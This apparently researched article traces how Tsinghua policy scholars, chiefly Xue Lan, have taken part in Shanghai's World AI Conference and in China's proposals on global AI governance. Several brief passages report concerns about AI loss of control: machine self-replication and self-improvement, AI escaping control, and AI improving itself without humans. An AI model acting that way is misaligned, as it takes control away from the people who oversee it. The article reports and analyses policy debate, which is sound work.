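# Tsinghua public policy scholars at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

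## What is the World AI Conference, and how did Tsinghua's policy scholars come to speak there?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual event in Shanghai, first held in September 2018, that combines a trade exhibition, technical talks and policy forums. It has become the main venue where China presents its proposals for international rules and institutions to govern AI. Policy scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing also speak there. The best known of them, Xue Lan, chairs the national expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Because officials and scholars both discuss AI governance at the conference, outsiders can easily mistake one for the other.

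### From company showcase to intergovernmental meeting

Company speakers dominated the first conference, but the state organised it. According to the Global Legal Post, the co-organisers included the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), and the national academies of sciences and of engineering. Vice-premier Liu He gave a speech. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and China's premier since 2023, read a letter from President Xi Jinping, who wrote that countries needed to discuss legislation, security, employment and governance with each other.

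The company heads spoke next. Fujian University of Technology's compilation of their speeches, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, includes Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Lei Jun of Xiaomi. Governance came up from the first morning, though mostly businessmen raised it. Pony Ma asked whether people could make AI "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable". Robin Li put safety and controllability first among four ethical principles. Jack Ma pointed out that nobody had regulated early aircraft with the methods used for trains, and argued that officials should look after road safety and leave the fate of the taxi trade to the market.

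The exhibition then grew from 5,000 square metres and 142 exhibitors in 2018 to 40,000 square metres and 324 exhibitors in 2021, by the organisers' count (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021). A dedicated governance forum seems to have been added to the programme in 2019. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai on the national expert committee, said that the 2020 forum was the second in a row (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*).

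The diplomatic side is more recent. The event's full title is now the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The second part is intergovernmental, and China makes its official announcements there. The conference almost certainly took this title in July 2024, when it issued the Shanghai Declaration, a statement on global AI governance. *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* (史, 2024) observed that every earlier conference had set aside a section for governance, but none had treated it at so high a level or with so many participants. The title was certainly in use a year later, since *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (王 and 张, 2025) applies it to the July 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, states signed a treaty in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) reports.

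### What "at WAIC" can mean

A statement "at WAIC" may come from very different occasions, and how much weight it carries depends on which one.

Government officials lead the opening session. In July 2021, Li Qiang and the industry minister Xiao Yaqing gave the speeches and Shanghai's mayor presided, according to Kankan News (2021). The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) lists Hong Kong's chief executive and a director of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization among that year's guests. Officials' statements in this session are government policy, or at least the city's.

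Most of the programme consists of forums, and universities and companies host many of them. In 2021 the organisers counted two plenary sessions, eleven theme forums, nearly a hundred smaller events and 1,261 speakers. Google's *让 AI 触手可及* (2018) describes a half-day forum that the company ran for more than a thousand people at the first conference. Tongji University (2021) organised one for the presidents of academic associations. Such a forum commits only its host and speakers, even when officials attend. The events that Tsinghua's scholars have run since 2023 are forums of this kind. In 2021 the opening ceremony drew about 73 million online views, while the governance forum came fifth among all sessions with about 1.5 million.

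Closed-door meetings are by invitation and leave very little public record. The organisers' review of 2021 lists no private policy meetings, though it is detailed enough to include a count of the sessions that matched buyers with exhibitors (eight). A scholar might well have more influence in a private meeting than on stage, but outsiders mostly cannot check this.

### The scholars and their posts

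Xue earned his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught in the United States and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he was associate dean, then executive associate dean, then dean of its School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM), according to his biography at Schwarzman College, a Tsinghua graduate college where he is now dean. He also heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). In government, he chairs the national expert committee and is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. He has served on the leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body, which lists both his university and committee posts.

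Three colleagues matter for what follows. Zhu Xufeng is the present dean of SPPM. Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian are vice deans of I-AIIG.

I-AIIG hosts the forums at WAIC, though people often describe the whole group as "Tsinghua's public policy school", understandably given Xue's eighteen years in that school's leadership. Tsinghua founded the institute in April 2020 at university level, outside any single faculty, so that it could draw on several disciplines. Its brief is much narrower than that of SPPM, which is a school of public administration in general. According to its own description, reprinted by d-arts.cn, the institute aims to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the field and to give intellectual support to China's participation in international AI governance. Before it came to Shanghai, it had already started its own series, the International AI Cooperation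 and Governance Forum, which is separate from WAIC. It held the first one in Beijing in December 2020, with support from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2020).

Xue is both a Tsinghua scholar and a government adviser. The national expert committee works under the Ministry of Science and Technology. In October 2019 the vice-minister Li Meng listed the committee and its principles among the ministry's recent measures and said they showed China's basic attitude to developing AI responsibly, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). So Xue is not an outside critic when he speaks at WAIC, and it would be surprising if he contradicted the government there on anything important. But his posts are advisory, and he cannot commit the government to anything.

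This makes agreement between Xue and official documents hard to interpret. If one of his points later appears in a government text, he may have persuaded the officials, or he may have been explaining a position they had already settled. Readers cannot tell which from the wording alone. Sources also describe his role differently. Dou's 2020 headline presents him as the head of the national committee, whereas SenseTime (2021), the AI company that hosted him at the conference a year later, introduced him as a professor and college dean and did not mention the committee.

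### 2018: the Shanghai Initiative

Tsinghua took part in the first conference as a research university engaged in scientific cooperation. SenseTime lists it among the initiators of the Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance, and China Daily's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference opens in Shanghai* (2018) reports the alliance's launch in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. There is no known record of Xue speaking at the conference that year.

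On the second day of the 2018 conference, industry experts and academicians presented that year's governance document, the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, on the sidelines. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) summarises it. Its backers wanted laws and ethical norms to settle who is responsible for AI security in each kind of use, protection for privacy and data, and efforts to keep military abuse of AI from threatening peace. They also called for risk assessment and security oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines".

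That last demand came four years before ChatGPT, at a trade-heavy event where most talks were about smart speakers, driverless cars and medical imaging.

He names no drafters, so it is unclear whether anyone from Tsinghua helped to write it. The only available lead points to Shanghai. In July 2019 the city set up an expert advisory committee on AI industry security under the academician He Jifeng, and the committee issued an initiative with nearly the same name, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). It is unknown whether the two texts share any authors.

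### 2019: eight principles and a lecture

The national expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) dated its governance principles 17 June 2019, about ten weeks before that year's WAIC. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. In the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), the preamble includes a better balance between development and governance among the aims.

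Two of the eight principles, open collaboration and agile governance, relate directly to what Xue and the government later said in Shanghai. Under open collaboration, the committee favours an international governance framework with broad consensus, provided it fully respects each country's own principles and practices. Agile governance means regulating a fast-changing technology through early, light and frequently revised rules instead of one fixed law. Here the committee asks regulators to respect the way AI develops, find and resolve risks promptly, and apply the principles throughout a product's life. It also asks for continuing research into the risks of "more advanced" future AI, but this is vaguer than the Shanghai Initiative, which had named specific processes of concern.

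At WAIC, which opened on 29 August 2019, Pony Ma called for global governance of AI and warned against technological separation between countries, as Yicai Global's *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (2019) reports. There is again no known record of Xue speaking there. He did lecture at a university in Shanghai that October, but the lecture was unconnected with WAIC. Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021) records his argument.

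Xue's argument is roughly that China came late to the earlier industrial revolutions and could reduce the damage by studying what had gone wrong elsewhere. It is now among the leaders in AI and some other fields, so it has less foreign experience to copy, and the government has to foresee social effects and learn as it goes. Xue concluded that officials should give up the one-sided pursuit of efficiency, work with companies and the public, and use weak interventions to get strong policy effects. The host of Sinica's *Agile Governance*, a podcast he was interviewed on in 2026, calls him one of the architects of the idea in China.

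### 2020 to 2022: first appearances

Xue's first documented appearance at WAIC is an interview with Dou at the 2020 conference, which ran from 9 to 11 July according to CEIBS (2020), a Shanghai business school. (Dou's article is dated 12 June, presumably a slip for July.) Xue said that the 2019 principles were working, in that more companies had adopted internal rules based on them. He was less happy about privacy. He said companies should collect as little user data as possible and guard what they already held more strictly, both on their own initiative and under legislation. He thought this was in their interest, since users would trust their products more. The interview places him at the conference but does not show that he gave a speech in the governance forum.

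Two other Tsinghua professors, neither of them in the governance group, were more visible that year. *预警？预防？AI战“疫”还有哪些可能* (张 and 唐, 2020) describes the opening-day dialogue, in which the economist Zhu Min and the computer scientist Harry Shum discussed AI and the pandemic. Meanwhile, Shanghai's own specialists were applying the national principles. Their nine proposals, set out in Xinmin Weekly (2020), began with a platform for international cooperation and also covered standards, industry self-discipline, assessment and supervision. The magazine names no Tsinghua scholar in connection with them. So the committee's work reached the conference some time before Tsinghua's institute did.

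On 9 July 2021 Xue spoke at a company's forum, in a public dialogue with Xu Li, the chief executive of SenseTime, on how to balance innovation and ethics. Xue mainly argued that "we should strengthen international cooperation on AI regulation", so that countries could jointly make sure AI develops safely. Xu agreed that AI should be controllable but described SenseTime's ethics as "development-oriented". The only account of the dialogue is the company's own publicity, which is unlikely to report disagreement.

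The committee released its next major text, a set of ethical norms for AI, in September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, two months after WAIC. The norms turn the general principles into requirements for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI, including that people must be able to stop a system at any time. Xue told Schwarzman College in an interview that the committee chose Zhongguancun because it was the country's best-known forum on scientific and technological innovation, so releasing the norms there would reach the most people. Evidently he did not yet see WAIC as the natural place to launch a national document on AI. He also said norms were needed because small problems that people ignore can pile up until society turns against a technology and its development stops. He argued that innovation and governance therefore have to move together.

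No record of Xue at the 2022 conference has surfaced, and it is unclear whether Liang, Xiao or Zhu took part in any of these five years. I-AIIG began running its own forum there in 2023.

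## What have the Tsinghua scholars argued and released at the conference since 2023?

According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the institute's 2026 forum at WAIC was its fourth in consecutive years, which puts the first in 2023. No programme, speaker list or report from the 2023 forum has been found. The other three have a fair amount of documentation, most of it from the institute itself.

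### 2024: frontier AI, and a report written with Alibaba

On 4 July 2024, the conference's opening day, I-AIIG held a forum on governing "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. Xue chaired the keynote session, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). The speakers included Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) reports that Yao thought very large models urgently needed rules. Xue said that AI was developing far faster than regulators could adjust, and that no single regulator could manage it.

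The forum launched a white paper of Chinese case studies and an "AI for Good" partnership programme. The more important document was a report, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (2024), or "Global AI Governance and China's Solution". Xue presented it as research that he and his team had compiled, according to 史. However, its byline shows that two employees of Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, wrote the consultation draft with two I-AIIG researchers, and that Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng reviewed it.

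The draft argues that governance should serve development. It says generative AI had only just begun to turn from a tool into a product. People used it for writing, search and coding, but it had barely entered core industrial work, and nobody understood its risks well. The draft therefore urges governments to be patient, fund basic research and education, leave computing power and data mainly to the market, and avoid rules so far ahead of the technology that they depress the industry's expectations. It ends by calling a failure to develop the greatest risk. Its premise that the technology was at such an early stage was soon out of date, since two years later the same forum launched a framework for AI systems that act on their own.

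The international proposals are more specific. The authors want a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Many others had asked for one, and the UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. The authors also want each country to have a single point of contact for cooperation, and countries to discuss accepting each other's test results. They suggest shared platforms for computing power, data, evaluation and warnings about risks.

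Alibaba's influence is easy to see. In one box the authors cite the company's models as evidence of China's competitiveness, and they credit big cloud companies, including Alibaba, with making computing power cheaper. Alibaba would have to comply with any early rules, so its staff are not neutral judges of whether rules should come early.

### 2025: from consensus to action

The next forum took place on 27 July 2025 at an Alibaba site on the Shanghai riverside, with the theme "win-win cooperation and joint governance". The guest list was more diplomatic. I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) lists Li Meng, by then a former vice-minister of science and technology; Zou Xiaoli of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs; and Marwala, who spoke by video. Marwala's university and I-AIIG had just signed a memorandum that they hoped would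 lead to a United Nations AI centre.

Xue released a report there, *From Consensus to Action: Building an Inclusive and Equitable Global AI Governance Framework*. According to the report, discussion has moved from theory to practice, and there is wide support for putting people at the centre of AI governance and attending to development, security and fairness. But the report also describes the consensus as fragile, enforcement as weak, and countries as uneven in carrying out their commitments. Its priorities are to build human-centred values into AI, set up agile governance frameworks, create "security zones" for cooperation among major countries, and widen international networks so that more countries can take part.

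The security zones are the most distinctive proposal. I-AIIG's summary does not define them, but Xue used nearly the same phrase nine months later, at a discussion in Washington that the US senator Bernie Sanders convened. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he spoke of finding "safe zones", areas where the United States and China have a mutual interest despite their rivalry. His example was AI safety, where scientists from both countries could develop standards, technology and protocols together. If the term means the same thing in the 2025 report, a security zone is a subject that rivals agree to keep open for cooperation.

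It is less clear how the report would fix weak enforcement. Agile governance favours light rules, and a wider network would have more members to hold to those rules. I-AIIG's summary does not identify who would check whether governments and companies keep their commitments.

Xue then moderated a conversation between Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States. Mundie said that informal Chinese-American talks on AI had begun soon after Henry Kissinger first met Chinese leaders (presumably his late meetings about AI, not those of 1971). He expected AI to change from a tool under human control into something like a partner, and wanted the two countries to set up stable ways of cooperating before misunderstandings grew. Cui wanted both governments to drop zero-sum thinking and build a fair system of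 governance together. Both agreed that competition could coexist with shared governance. Since both had left the posts that made them prominent, their agreement is weak evidence of what either government would accept.

John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, complained at the closing roundtable that the United States was fixated on winning, Europe held discussions and China built frameworks, while nobody coordinated the whole effort.

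### 2026: an index, a framework and a private meeting

The forum on 18 July 2026 took its theme, "From Consensus to Action", from the title of the 2025 report. I-AIIG organised it with Higgins's association and a United Nations University project on responsible AI. Alexander De Croo, the head of the United Nations Development Programme, argued in his keynote that people should judge AI by technical breakthroughs and also by whether it improves healthcare, schooling and farming in poorer countries. Xue moderated a panel that included Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, and opened it by saying that the question was now how to govern AI in practice, no longer whether to govern it.

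He also presented a consultation draft of the World AI Capacity Index, which covers 92 countries and is probably the most ambitious thing the institute has released at WAIC. I-AIIG defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. Because institutions count as an input, the index assesses development and governance in one model.

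Judging by their names, three of the model's six components (knowledge creation, technology diffusion and value generation) concern development, and the other three (strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning) concern governance. Adaptive learning presumably means how well a state revises its rules as it gains experience. The main finding is that development is outpacing governance in many countries. Regulatory institutions and participation in setting international standards are also unevenly distributed.

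Xue has argued for years that development is ahead of governance, and the index now provides data to support him. But the finding depends on choices that the institute's announcement does not explain. Comparing development with governance requires putting research output and regulatory capacity on a common scale, and there is no natural one. If the index scored each country by its rank among the 92, for example, the average rank would be the same for development and governance, so development could be ahead in some countries only if it were behind in others. The weights also matter, because in a simple weighted average, a country with a strong industry and weak regulators could still get a high total. The announcement includes neither weights nor country scores, so outsiders cannot yet judge the index.

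I-AIIG seems to have been moving towards measurement for a while. The previous November, it had issued an annual overview, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025). Another team at WAIC was also working on measurement. The day before Tsinghua's forum, Gao Qiqi and colleagues released the separate Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), which concentrates on developing countries.

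Zhu Xufeng launched the Agent Safety Governance Framework, version 1.0. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, for instance by operating other software. The framework is a method for spotting new risks from agents, and it proposes measures for assessing what an agent can do, classifying the threats it poses, and choosing policy responses. That order is sensible because an agent that can only read files needs less supervision than one that can make payments. The public description includes no threat classes and no level of capability at which a developer would have to act, and it is unclear whether any company or regulator has agreed to use the framework.

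Liang Zheng introduced a series of volumes on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport, continuing the case studies of 2024 and 2025. Higgins's association and a Chinese vehicle-testing company launched a safety rating programme for AI in cars. This programme is closer to enforcement than most of what the scholars themselves have released, because it tests products.

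I-AIIG's own figures hardly support its claim that this forum was its largest and most successful at WAIC. It reported over 500 registered attendees and nearly half a million livestream viewers for 2025, but more than 300 people in person and over 150,000 online views for 2026. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 figure counts registrations rather than attendance and the two online figures may cover different platforms. Perhaps the institute was referring to the number of partners and launches. No independent count has surfaced for either year.

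The same day, Tsinghua's scholars took part in a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese universities and research institutes, organised it, and I-AIIG was one of four co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from the United States, Britain, India and other countries, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

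Yao opened the meeting by naming three risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own thinking. He argued that safety needs open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests. Xue spoke on assessing national AI capability, apparently the subject of that day's index. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, and what AI safety institutes should do. I-AIIG's account records no agreement on either point and, despite the meeting's title, nothing specific about power grids, banks or other infrastructure.

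### Xue's argument, step by step

Xue's remarks at WAIC are mostly short versions of an argument he made most fully at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024. A State Council research centre hosts the forum, an annual meeting of Chinese officials and foreign business leaders. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) summarises the argument in five steps.

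1. Technology moves faster than rules. Every law has to go through rounds of justification and consultation, so it arrives late.
2. Regulators and companies each lack what the other knows. Companies do not know what worries the government most, and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring. Sometimes neither side knows, which Xue calls "common ignorance".
3. Misuse is cheap and prevention is expensive.
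4. International bodies overlap. Professional associations, international organisations and companies all have a stake and some ability to act. None answers to the others, and their efforts may conflict, so nobody is in charge.
5. The United States and China are rivals in technology, although AI governance cannot work without both.

In the summary of the third step, Xue says that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might do. Taken literally, that would be an argument against prevention. He presumably meant that defending against misuse costs far more than committing it, a familiar problem in computer security that supports his case for government action.

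He offered five remedies: more safety research, especially joint research between countries; agile governance; self-regulation by companies; stronger global governance; and an end to "small yard, high fence", the American policy of strict controls on selected technologies. In Washington he said that under agile governance, governments should not only make early, revisable rules but also stop playing cat and mouse with companies and look for risks with them. He said they should punish companies heavily only when there is a clear danger to the public interest.

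The diagnosis is persuasive, but it can support strict regulation as well as light regulation. If laws always arrive late, a government can also write strict rules in advance that take effect once a system reaches a certain level of capability. Revision works well when the first mistakes are small enough to correct, but a loss of control over AI, which Xue considers the most worrying risk, might leave no chance to revise anything.

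### What he tells other audiences

Xue has signed a call for strict rules of this kind. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which he wrote with Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, appeared in the journal Science on 20 May 2024, about six weeks before the WAIC forum. SPPM (清华大学公共管理学院) posted the English text with a Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). The paper calls for requirements that tighten automatically when AI passes set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Developers of frontier systems would have to show, with evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and give outside auditors full access from the start of development. They would also be legally liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. Large companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets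 on safety and ethical use.

The draft report with Alibaba that Xue presented in Shanghai that July cites the Science paper but differs on which mistake is worse. The Science paper argues that being unprepared does far more harm than preparing too early, while the draft warns mainly against regulating too early. The draft also expects technical and industrial progress to solve the problems that technology creates, whereas the Science paper argues that safety problems are unlikely to resolve themselves as systems become more capable. They still differ over timing, although the Science paper would spare small, predictable models and the draft accepts that a loss of control could be catastrophic.

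Neither text reliably shows Xue's own view, because he was one of 25 co-authors of one and presented the other, which other people had drafted. The Chinese translation on SPPM's site is also milder in places. It omits the demand that regulators mandate whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The English states that regulators "can and should" require access for auditors, but the Chinese has only "can". The translator shortened much of that passage, so the aim may have been brevity rather than caution.

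Xue's tone on AI risk has varied both at home and abroad. Around the 2024 conference, he told a Chinese audience that if AI escaped control, the conflict would no longer be between countries but between silicon-based and carbon-based life, 环球网 reported. In Washington, where Sanders wanted to talk about human extinction, Xue mostly described agile governance and China's step-by-step lawmaking.

He joined that discussion online. It took place on the evening of 29 April 2026 (the morning of 30 April in Beijing), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Much of what he said repeated points made in Shanghai: international efforts were fragmented, governance lagged behind technology, and geopolitics stood in the way. But he was franker about China. At the 2024 conference's plenary session he had called its system of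 AI rules relatively complete, according to *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜阳, 叶薇, 马亚宁 and colleagues, 2024). In the Washington discussion he said that it still had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) keeps that admission but differs from Pekingnology's transcript in smaller ways. It describes AI as a change that people must learn to "embrace", rather than "cope with" as in the transcript. Xue also says in the transcript that "we organized" the Chinese AI companies that signed updated safety commitments at WAIC in 2025, while the institute's version mentions only that the companies signed. I-AIIG may have published his prepared notes, so these differences may not be deliberate edits. If the "we" was accurate, Xue had a more practical role in that year's conference than the forum's programme suggests.

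At the end of July 2026, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him, which Pekingnology translated. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption to society as a whole, and said again that governance was struggling to keep up. He was also more alarmed than he had been in Washington. He mentioned growing concern that frontier models might already have entered a dangerous phase, and said that people must keep ultimate control and that the world must avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. These views are closer to the Science paper than to the 2024 draft. The change may have more to do with two years of technical progress than with the audience.

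What he says seems to depend more on his audience when he talks about the two governments. He told Senator Sanders that the United States and China had a common interest in safety and in helping poorer countries, and that it was inaccurate to say they were in an AI race, because companies from anywhere might end up ahead. In the People's Daily he said that no other country guided AI as actively as China and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present. In a talk to a Chinese academic audience that year, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he described a long-term competition between whole systems of technology, institutions and public trust. He said that building such a system would help China move from following others to shaping the technology worldwide.

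## What did China announce at the conference from 2023 to 2025, and did the scholars shape it?

The official announcements at WAIC in July 2023 were about industry. At the opening on 6 July, the organisers unveiled an alliance to pool training data for large models, a centre for testing such models, and a Shanghai investment fund for digital transformation, according to 环球网's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023). Wang Ke's *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (2023) reports that Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, told the audience that China's core AI industry was worth 500 billion yuan and included more than 4,300 companies. The ministry's next aim was a complete domestic chain from chips to models. More than 30 large language models were on show, according to Liu's *Over 30 LLMs Go on Show at WAIC 2023* (2023).

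There is no known Chinese declaration on global governance from the 2023 conference. The nearest thing to an announcement on international governance came from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which launched an alliance on AI in manufacturing with Shanghai's government among the founding partners. UNIDO (2023) said the alliance would develop ethical guidelines and make policy recommendations. The alliance seems to have been launched twice, since China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reports the launch as news a year later.

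### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing three months later, on 18 October 2023, when he opened the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. According to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the initiative called for AI that serves people, a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, help for developing countries, and discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, which was plainly aimed at American export controls.

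Chinese officials and scholars present the later Shanghai announcements as a continuation of the Initiative, so the two are easily confused. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the Shanghai Declaration as a way to extend and implement the Initiative. At WAIC in 2025, the deputy foreign minister called the Initiative the blueprint for global AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China also still uses the Initiative outside the conference, and its contribution to a United Nations commission that November opens with it (China, 2025).

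### The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024

It is unclear who issued the Shanghai Declaration. China Daily reported that the city released it on 4 July 2024, but in another article wrote only that it "was issued at the conference". The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is written in the first person plural ("we agree", "we decide") and has no signatories, so "we" could mean the organisers, the city, the Chinese government or everyone who attended.

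The declaration is not legally binding because no state signed it or formally consented to it, as states must for a treaty to bind them. It has no secretariat, reporting duty or deadline, and it closes with the hope of "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry.

The declaration's commitments fall under five headings: development, safety, the governance system, public participation and social well-being. The safety commitments are the most concrete. Countries should set up risk-based testing and ethical review of research, and AI systems should be open to review, monitoring and tracing. The declaration also promises a joint fight against AI-generated disinformation. On governance, it supports the United Nations as the "main channel" and a larger voice for developing countries.

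Under a less noticed clause, foreign AI suppliers should obey the receiving country's laws and respect its social system and values. This would protect both a poor country's privacy law and a government's censorship rules.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

In a speech introducing the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang made three suggestions, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) summarises. The first was wider access to AI, with China sharing its experience and products, especially with the Global South (roughly, the developing countries). The second was joint research and more open-source technology, meaning software and models that anyone may download and adapt. The third was joint governance. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that Li wanted countries to agree early on a global framework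 and rules.

Li had made almost the same three suggestions at the 2024 conference, in a different order. His proposal for WAICO was new. He made it in the speech, and it does not appear in the Action Plan. Reuters (2025) reported that Li also called AI governance fragmented, as Xue had been doing for some time.

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has thirteen points, none of which gives a deadline or an amount of funding. Most sentences begin "we need to" without saying who "we" are, and only points 8 and 11 name organisations that would do any of the work.

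**Infrastructure and data (points 4, 6 and 7).** The plan calls on countries to build clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity faster, and to help the Global South use them. It proposes a unified system of standards for computing power and joint standards for AI's energy and water use. It also calls on countries to "explore" a global mechanism or platform for sharing data while protecting privacy. It does not specify who would run the platform or pay for the data centres.

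**Open source (point 5).** The plan calls on governments, industry and universities to build open-source communities across borders, share technical documentation, make products compatible with each other, and let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow freely. It does not define "non-sensitive", so presumably each government would decide for itself what counts, and a government that restricts chip exports could claim to comply.

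**Standards (point 8).** Here the plan does name the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It supports their role and calls for industry to speed up work on technical standards for security and ethics. These organisations already write AI standards, so the request is for more of their existing work.

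**Safety (points 9 and 10).** Under the plan, governments should be the first to use reliable AI in hospitals, schools and transport, and should assess those systems regularly. More generally, the plan calls for risk assessment, management by category and tier, shared information about threats, and an emergency response. It also calls for more research into making AI interpretable, so that people can understand why a system produces a given output. But it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop or report, and names no agency to receive a report.

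**The United Nations (point 11).** Under the plan, countries should support two new UN mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is the plan's most definite request, because the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, had already mandated both.

**Capacity building (point 12)** is the point that is clearest about who should act. Under it, "leading countries in AI" should help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets, and set up platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. It sets no minimum contribution for any country.

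The remaining points encourage innovation, the use of AI across industry, and dialogue among companies and research institutes. The document reads more like an agenda for cooperation than a plan with assigned tasks and deadlines.

### What happened in the following year

*全球人工智能治理趋势*, by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. It was released for the 2026 conference and is not a detached assessment, because the Fudan centre that published it was launched at the opening ceremony of WAIC 2025, according to the editor's note to Chen (2026), *AI for good, co-creating the future*. Nobody outside China appears to have published a comparable assessment, so most of the figures below have no independent check.

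Both UN mechanisms now exist. The scientific panel has 40 members, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. China backed them, but UN members had agreed to create them ten months before the Action Plan, so the plan can hardly have led to their creation. The review has a general problem with dates. It lists a General Assembly resolution on capacity building, which 143 states co-sponsored or supported, as progress made "since" the plan. The Assembly adopted that resolution before the plan, in its 78th session, which ended in September 2024.

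Open models have spread widely. Alibaba had released more than 400 by February 2026, and users had downloaded them over a billion times from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with an Alibaba model as the base for its South-East Asian language system. A team in Uganda built a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Such models help countries that could not train their own from scratch. However, Alibaba has commercial reasons to release models and would probably have done so even without a plan.

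The weather-warning system MAZU is a better example of official action. The China Meteorological Administration gave a version for cities to Djibouti and Mongolia at the 2025 conference, according to China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025). The Fudan review reports that by April 2026 seven countries had installed MAZU and more than 40 were using it through the cloud. Training was on a smaller scale, with 38 participants from 21 countries at a workshop in Shanghai in October 2025.

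Progress was slowest where the plan needs several governments to build something together. The World Data Organization, founded in Beijing in March 2026 to narrow the data gap between countries, is perhaps closest to the proposed data platform, but Yao Xu and colleagues class it with non-governmental organisations. Ministers from China and South-East Asia agreed to work towards a joint AI safety network. A year after the plan called for mutual recognition of safety assessments, the review still lists the lack of mutually recognised rules and standards as a cost to business. It also acknowledges that some platforms and projects have yet to be proven in operation.

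### The American plan, and objections to the Chinese one

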